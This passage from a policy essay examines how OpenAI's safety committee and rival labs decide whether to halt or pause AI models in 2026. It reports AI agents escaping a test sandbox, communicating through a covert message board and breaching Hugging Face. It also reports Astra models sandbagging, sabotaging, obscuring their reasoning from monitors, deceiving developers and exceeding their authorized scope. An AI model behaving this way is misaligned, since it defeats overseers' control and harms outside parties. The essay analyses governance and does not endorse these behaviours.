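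The two readings overlap, because better preparation would have helped under either. An investigation could have established which allegations were true. Confirmed findings would have given Murati and others something to support in public, and might also have persuaded the directors to keep Altman under closer supervision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that people still dispute what happened in the boardroom, but the evidence that the board acted hastily is much stronger than the evidence that a majority at OpenAI wanted Altman gone and was afraid to say so.

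Halting a deployment would probably have met less resistance than dismissing Altman did. If the board had delayed one model for six weeks, employees would have kept their jobs, most of the value of their shares and a chief executive they liked. But the directors would still have needed Altman and his staff to carry out the halt, and Microsoft already had its own copies of some OpenAI models.

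## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

Since September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has been able to hold back a model without firing anyone. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has testified that the committee formally requested two delays and met no resistance. Harder cases followed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI released its first model with a "Critical" rating for hacking ability, then cancelled the next one. It is unclear what role the committee played in those decisions, although its formal powers are clear.

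### The October 2025 memorandum

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control of it. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object, on conditions recorded in the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. A member worried about a model therefore doesn't have to show that it exceeded those thresholds. The commercial company must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

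On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore can't defend a release, or their silence about it, by arguing that a six-week delay would hurt investors, though they may still privately care about that.

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and can't be a director of the commercial company, though he may attend all of the commercial board's meetings. The other members may sit on the commercial board. The committee had four members when O'Brien (2025) interviewed its chair, Kolter, for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. At that time, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the commercial board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers who criticized the restructuring. The other three members therefore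 sat on both boards, and they could outvote him if the committee decides by majority.

### From the Safety Advisory Group to the committee

OpenAI's halt procedure is its Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical research, hacking, and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Altman or someone he designates makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker explains, and the Safety and Security Committee can step in.

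By the time the committee considers a release, management has usually decided in favor of it, so a member who objects is opposing the chief executive. Objecting is easier if the member knows that the advisory group also had doubts. The memorandum entitles the chair to the safety information that the commercial board receives, but it doesn't cover information that management keeps from that board. The committee may have wider rights under the September 2024 resolution that set out its authority, but OpenAI hasn't published that resolution.

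OpenAI hasn't published the committee's voting rule or its contract with the commercial company either. On a committee of four, the voting rule could easily decide the outcome. Two doubters can stop a release if it needs a majority's approval, but they have to find a third if a halt needs a majority. "Approval right" suggests the first arrangement, while Kolter's statement that the committee can "request delays" sounds more like the second. Under the formula from the five-member model, applied to four members, a successful halt must be worth more than the loss from a failed one if the rule requires three votes, but only more than a third of that loss if it requires two.

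It is also unclear what counts as a safety and security action. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish the part of the contract that defines the term, because the definition determines what needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft had a similar weakness, since someone had to decide which versions of GPT-4 it would review.

### Two formal delays and many requests for data

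In his 2025 interview, Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had met no pushback. He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model.

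Kolter's testimony about the two delays is better evidence of real power than anything from Axon's ethics board or the joint board with Microsoft. It also fits the idea that delaying a model meets less resistance than dismissing a popular chief executive. But he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management may have accepted the delays easily because they were short, or because it already had the same worries. Both delays also came before the harder cases of that summer. Kolter was under oath, but he sits on the board of the nonprofit that Musk was suing, and a committee that seemed to work helped the defense.

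The requests for data can stop a release without anyone voting no. Suppose the professor on the imaginary committee of five asks the company to rerun the malicious-software test with 500 new prompts, which takes three weeks. The company can't release the model until the final review is finished, and the review can't finish until the results arrive, so the professor has delayed the release by three weeks without accusing anyone.

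Asking a question is much safer for a member than objecting, because a failed objection leaves the member isolated. An unnecessary question does very little harm to the member who asked it, and colleagues can support a question without deciding whether the model is dangerous. If one member's question is enough to hold up the review, that member doesn't need allies. The answer can also make later agreement easier, because all the members see the same new result. Management can't easily refuse the request, because it would look as if it had something to hide.

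Asking questions can delay a release only if the release waits for the review. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had cleared it, and no question from a board member would have delayed that test. The delay also ends when the requested data arrives. If the results are still worrying and management still wants to launch, someone has to object. A committee that relies on questions may never find out whether it can win an open disagreement.

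Members' questions can also cause false halts that are hard to notice. A formal request for a delay presumably comes with a reason that others can criticize, but a member can keep asking for one more test without ever saying what result would be good enough. Some of the delays Kolter mentioned may have happened because the company's paperwork was incomplete, so not all of them should count as times when the committee stopped something dangerous.

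### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in.

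In late May, during earlier training runs, an internal team first saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, along with cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared software service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required", according to OpenAI's August technical report.

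Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

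Several people could have prevented this. The on-call staff could have recommended stopping the run in June, and whoever approved the restart in July could have waited. Both decisions look bad now, but a test of hacking ability produces alarming alerts even when it is going well, because the agents are supposed to attack things. The people who restarted the tests had also just fixed the flaws they had found.

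There is no public evidence that anyone wanted to stop the tests but kept quiet for lack of support, so the incident doesn't look like a coordination failure. A bigger problem was that nobody had all the relevant information. The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, even though the team in May and the responders in June had both seen the board. If these groups had shared what they knew on 6 July, the case for keeping the tests off would have been much stronger.

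Uncertainty about authority may have played a part too. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An engineer who is unsure of their authority risks more by stopping an expensive test than by letting it continue, especially if the alert turns out to be harmless.

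For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the tests continued because nobody had shown that they needed to stop. The rule also removes most of the personal risk of pausing a test, since the responder is just following it. It will produce more unnecessary pauses. If one severe alert in 20 is real, pausing for every unresolved alert makes sense as long as missing a real one is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. That seems very likely for a test that can restart the next morning.

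The rule depends on the monitoring system raising an alert, but OpenAI's monitors that read the models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. In November it introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

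The committee was badly placed to prevent the incident. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research only, so there was no release to halt. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, and it could have demanded stronger safeguards for testing, but only if someone had told it about the earlier problems. It isn't public whether anyone did. Its four part-time directors can't respond to alerts at night, but they could have made sure in advance that someone on call had clear authority to stop a test. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the committee would oversee the review of the incident.

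OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It began shutting down ExploitGym within a day of the alert on 19 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The Preparedness Framework's Critical level for hacking applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next major model, Astra, had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

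The threshold worked as a focal signal. OpenAI had set it long before anyone knew which model would reach it, so nobody had to be the first to say that Astra in particular was too dangerous. Treating "cannot rule out" as enough to act on also helped, because the definition is vague (it doesn't say how many systems count as "many") and waiting for everyone to agree that Astra met it could have taken a long time.

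But the framework worked much better for starting a pause than for ending one. It didn't specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, though OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. Astra became Critical before the update. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company announced on 18 August that it was revising the framework. OpenAI was therefore choosing the conditions for releasing Astra while preparing to release it, which is when a company is most tempted to set a standard its model can meet.

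OpenAI also applied the framework loosely. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework calls for stopping further development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back large training runs for future versions. It restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI says it had put new security requirements in place by then, and the framework's stop was presumably meant to last only until good safeguards were in place. But outsiders can't easily check whether the new requirements were good enough without a standard set in advance.

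In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

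OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) included some less reassuring results. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it invented identities to deceive developers. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

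These findings come from simulations and from tests that encouraged bad behavior, so they don't prove that the committee should have halted the release. But the institute's result conflicts with OpenAI's description of Astra as its best-aligned model, and it came more than three weeks after the launch. If the committee had asked for an outside test of this kind before its final review, it might have delayed the release without anyone having to oppose it.

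It isn't clear what the committee did. Neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions the committee or the Safety Advisory Group, and both use "we" for the company's judgments. If OpenAI followed its usual process, the advisory group made a recommendation, Altman or someone he had designated decided, and the committee reviewed the result. The committee therefore probably at least allowed the release. This doesn't show whether the members agreed or whether any kept doubts to themselves.

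### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope or for telling users accurately what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

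The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It was more deceptive about its own actions. It would also continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. But it was less likely to give up before finishing its work. Jain described this as a trade-off, because a model that persists through obstacles is also more likely to ignore limits.

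These problems fall outside the framework's three capability areas, so OpenAI seems to have stopped the model on judgment, not because it had crossed a preset threshold. The memorandum gives the committee the power to stop a model on the same basis, but there is no sign that it did so here. OpenAI's statement did not identify who made the decision, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called it a "seemingly unilateral" decision by the company. The simplest explanation is that management withdrew the model before the committee had to rule on it. The committee may still have influenced the decision if managers expected it to object or if it had asked about the two evaluations.

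In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said such decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the committee. This wording does not clearly require a review. Management could reasonably cancel a model without asking anyone, because a halt needs less checking than a release. It would be more worrying if management could also approve a release without a review.

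The cancellation had a commercial cost. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson dismissed suspicions of a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so OpenAI had a strong product to offer in the meantime. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it didn't lose most of its investment. Stopping a completely new model with no replacement ready would be much harder.

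This case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes stop a model itself, but not that the committee could make management stop one it wanted to release. Only the two formal delays are relevant to the committee's power to do so, and it isn't known how much management wanted to release those models.

### Part-time members and shared directors

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job with part-time members and, as far as is publicly known, no staff. Kolter also runs a university department. Without staff, the committee has to rely on the company for evidence and may not know enough about a model to ask the right questions. This weakens its questioning, which seems to have caused most of its delays. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the commercial company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit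 as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about who does safety research, so the remark may sound more dismissive than he intended.

The committee could probably get staff if it wanted them. The memorandum requires the commercial company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee still lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors are partly responsible.

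Nearly all of those directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Their legal duty to put the mission first on safety matters helps, and the annual training on that duty required by the memorandum may help too. But neither makes it pleasant to oppose colleagues they meet regularly on another board. In July 2026 OpenAI also appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer, which could create a conflict of interest, although a customer also has reasons to want safe models.

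In September 2026 the nonprofit added a more independent director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He is a director of the nonprofit only and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment seems to satisfy the memorandum's requirement that, by late October 2026, a director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Christiano's appointment addresses part of the criticism. The nonprofit's board now has two people who can see what the commercial board is doing and have no duties to it, so Kolter is less likely to be alone if he objects. Christiano also has the technical knowledge to question a safety assessment. But his seat on the nonprofit's board doesn't give him a vote on the committee, and one more part-time director can't replace a staff that reads test results every week.

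The committee's legal position also has a gap. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI risks penalties under California's AI safety law if it breaks the commitments in that document. Not For Private Gain points out that several commitments appear only in the older Preparedness Framework, including the stop at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging risks. As of September, the Preparedness Framework didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release either. That power rests on the memorandum and on a contract that isn't public.

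### The October 2026 dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three disputed this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident and considered talking to METR part of his job.

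The researchers wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the news site The Information. They feared the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Until then, they wrote, staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent safety organizations. If conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, employees would have to guess what was still allowed.

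OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Even if that is true, the firings could still frighten people. A company needs rules to protect some information, especially about models that can find unknown security flaws, and working on safety doesn't exempt anyone from them. But an employee deciding whether to share a worrying result with METR will think about what happened to Korbak. If the employee doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong, the safest choice is to say less than the rules allow.

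Because OpenAI fired three well-known researchers at once, employees who don't accept the company's explanation may also conclude that having a few allies wouldn't protect them if they objected. Employees who accept the explanation have no reason to see the firings as punishment for objecting.

The evidence that people have gone quiet is weak. The three researchers left before the effect they describe would have appeared, and they have a stake in the dispute. Before the firings, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development, so many were willing to take a public position under their own names, at least on that subject. A similar petition now would better test whether they still are, though Altman's own support for slowing down makes the subject easier to speak about than most.

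Korbak and Balesni studied whether OpenAI can monitor its models' reasoning and whether the models are aligned, and Wang helped lead the work of arguing that they are safe to deploy. The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on people in jobs like these to notice that a test result looks wrong and to tell someone. It therefore has good reason to ask whether they have held anything back since October, and it could interview some of them confidentially, without their managers present.

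## Anthropic, its rivals and the fear of pausing first, 2023 to 2026

Directors who want to halt a model have to consider other companies as well as their own colleagues, because a rival may take the market. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cited this risk as a reason for dropping a promise to stop training if safety lagged too far behind. Still, in November it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

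### How rivals affect a board's vote

The value of a halt depends partly on what other companies do. If they also hold back, a dangerous kind of model stays off the market for a while. If they don't, customers can buy something similar from a competitor a few weeks later, and the company that stopped has lost sales without making people much safer.

Suppose each member of the imaginary committee of five values a successful halt at 6 if rivals also hold back and at −4 if they don't. If *q* is the chance that rivals hold back, the halt is worth 10*q* − 4 on average, which is positive when *q* is above 0.4. If *q* is 0.3, the members would rather release the model even if they were sure of each other's votes. No voting rule would change this, because the members aren't failing to coordinate with each other.

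If the chance that rivals hold back is 50%, the halt is worth 1, so all five members would gain from it. But if a member loses 2 by backing a halt that fails, the formula for majority rule requires the halt to be worth more than 1.33, so they stay silent. To speak up, they would need to believe that the chance was above 53%. Under a unanimity rule, the halt would have to be worth more than 8, but it is worth only 6 even when rivals are certain to hold back. Doubts about rivals therefore make it harder for members to overcome their fear of objecting alone.

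By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, but the petition fits a stag hunt equally well, because a company would fear pausing alone in either game. But a company that kept going while its competitors paused could win many customers, so at least some companies are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where promises need inspection and penalties to back them.

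### The 2023 plan for pausing together

Companies could remove the penalty for going first by agreeing in advance that nobody pauses alone. In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
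2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, does the same with similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with an outside auditor, works out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

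Because rivals have to pause too, a company that finds a problem doesn't fall behind by admitting it. A director could vote for a halt without guessing what competitors would do. A failed test would also be a good focal signal, as long as everyone had agreed on what counted as failing.

Alaga and Schuett didn't set that threshold or say how similar two models must be for one's failure to stop the other, and both gaps are serious. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. Under the scheme, each competitor would have had to decide whether its own next model was similar to Astra, and would have had a strong commercial reason to decide that it wasn't.

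The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
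| Pausing requirement | Law, with fines | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least because money and prestige may outweigh public pressure, and a single company that stays out could cause severe harm. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it would work fairly well and companies might accept it. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts already agreed that AI companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

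Competition law is one obstacle. Some scholars and practitioners worry that a pausing agreement would break American and European antitrust law, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could instead sign a separate contract with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They expect this to avoid the problem, but note that they aren't antitrust experts. They may be too optimistic, because courts have sometimes treated matching contracts with one middleman as an agreement among the competitors.

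The other obstacle is verification. A company that tests its own models can keep the results just below the threshold, deliberately or not. An outside auditor makes this harder, but a company that has signed a contract can still decide to pay the penalty and carry on. A fine of $500 million won't stop a company that expects a month's head start to be worth $1 billion. If companies use different auditors, there is also a risk of false halts, because a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

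### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bound only Anthropic. It committed the company to stop training if it reached a certain capability threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, Semafor reported. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

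None of the companies in the earlier cases stated the fear of pausing first so plainly. The reasoning has some force. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones still release their models, and the careful company loses income, researchers and perhaps its influence over future rules. The old standard was also nearly impossible to meet, because nobody can be certain that a powerful model will be safe. And if Anthropic's leaders already doubted they would keep the promise, withdrawing it was more honest.

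But a promise to stop matters most when competitors are racing ahead, because that is when a company has the most to lose by stopping. The change also makes it harder to object inside the company. A director who wants a pause could point to a fixed trigger, but without one has to argue for the pause, and colleagues can answer that a rival will release the same thing next month. Rivals can also no longer rely on Anthropic to stop at a known point.

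According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of Anthropic's slowdown measures, the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that it had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the delay had probably given up much of a lead of several months. So dropping the pledge didn't mean that Anthropic would never accept a delay that weakened its position. But Anthropic was ahead at the time, and the executive's argument was about what to do when competitors are racing ahead.

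In June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. Tech Trenches said Anthropic had offered that month to slow down only if every rival did the same, and dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism is a bit strong, because a conditional promise is a sensible offer in a stag hunt. But requiring every rival to join amounts to a unanimity rule among companies. If each of five rivals is independently 80% likely to join, all five join only 33% of the time. A promise that depended on just the two strongest would take effect 64% of the time.

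### The calls to slow down in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress in AI capabilities should slow, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

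Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the company didn't promise to slow down alone. He thought agreed limits would require an antitrust waiver from the American government, a problem Alaga and Schuett had raised three years earlier.

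Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that Amodei was right. Within days, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a shared safety body.

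These statements made it common knowledge that the heads of competing companies said they wanted to slow down. In a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others will, that could be nearly enough for them to act together. But OpenAI would gain customers if Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI didn't, so Altman had a reason to endorse a slowdown whatever OpenAI planned to do. His endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do.

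The promise about evaluators is more useful because it would let each company find out whether the others were keeping their word. In *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express quoted Amodei as expecting voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had not given evaluators full employee-like access, because they have trade secrets to protect.

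OpenAI also paused without waiting for its rivals. It said in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. This pause shows that a company can sometimes stop alone despite fearing its rivals, but not how long it could stay paused.

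### Fear of losing to China

American companies also worry about Chinese competitors, which would not be bound by an agreement among American companies. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is large enough, a director can always cite China as a reason to vote against a halt.

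The fear may also be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might not shrink much. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. The estimate depends heavily on how much Chinese progress comes from following closely behind.

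### The November measures

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described as a follow-up to his September call. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay.

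Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It called this waiting period an experiment. Amodei wanted the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Only the pause on releases directly halts a deployment. It may not have hurt Anthropic much at first, because the company had released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI was in a similar position when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while GPT-6 Astra was still on sale.

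In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) modeled the training delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the later training run can use what its researchers learn in the meantime.

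The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. If it stays in place while AI is speeding up its own development, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model.

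None of this is close to the year or two that Amodei had said would help. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

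Both can be right. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, a six-week pause uses up almost half of it and gives the rest of the world two or three extra days. This is a good argument for coordination, because a company that pauses alone takes nearly all the losses and produces very little delay.

### Whether a costly first move changes expectations

Lifland's estimate of two to three days doesn't include any effect on other companies. The total effect could be much larger if the delay convinced a rival that Anthropic was serious about slowing down, and the rival slowed down too.

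Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would keep to a joint slowdown. Suppose also that a company that would keep to one makes a delay like November's 60% of the time, and a company that secretly means to race makes one 20% of the time. After seeing the delay, the rival should raise its estimate to 75%. That would be enough to change its choice in the earlier stag hunt, where a player who acted alone lost 6 and so needed to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate. But if a racing company would make such a delay 45% of the time, the estimate rises only to 57%, and the rival keeps racing.

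So the delay is informative only if a company that meant to race would probably not have delayed. Such a company might have, since better security protects Anthropic's own property. Tech Trenches also noted that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay.

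The delay was probably real, though. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement could have had legal consequences. A rival that wanted better evidence could ask evaluators inside Anthropic to confirm the dates.

Companies have matched each other's smaller moves quickly. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same day as Amodei. On 22 November OpenAI published sensitive figures about its models' training, and Anthropic followed with its own figures 12 days later. These moves required companies to reveal information but not to give up a product or a lead, so they are much easier to match than a pause. It is too early to tell whether anyone will match the training delay.

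If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, making a rival more confident that Anthropic will pause won't help much, because the rival may just see a chance to overtake it. Lifland's own, much more ambitious proposal is for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. That would be a far more convincing signal than six weeks, but the United States would also lose far more if China didn't respond.

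The November measures may also make it easier for Anthropic's directors to propose a longer delay, once they have seen the company accept a short one. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice, and the student groups in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment took joint risks more readily after early successes.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

The figures OpenAI published were for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor would have a lower score. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share.

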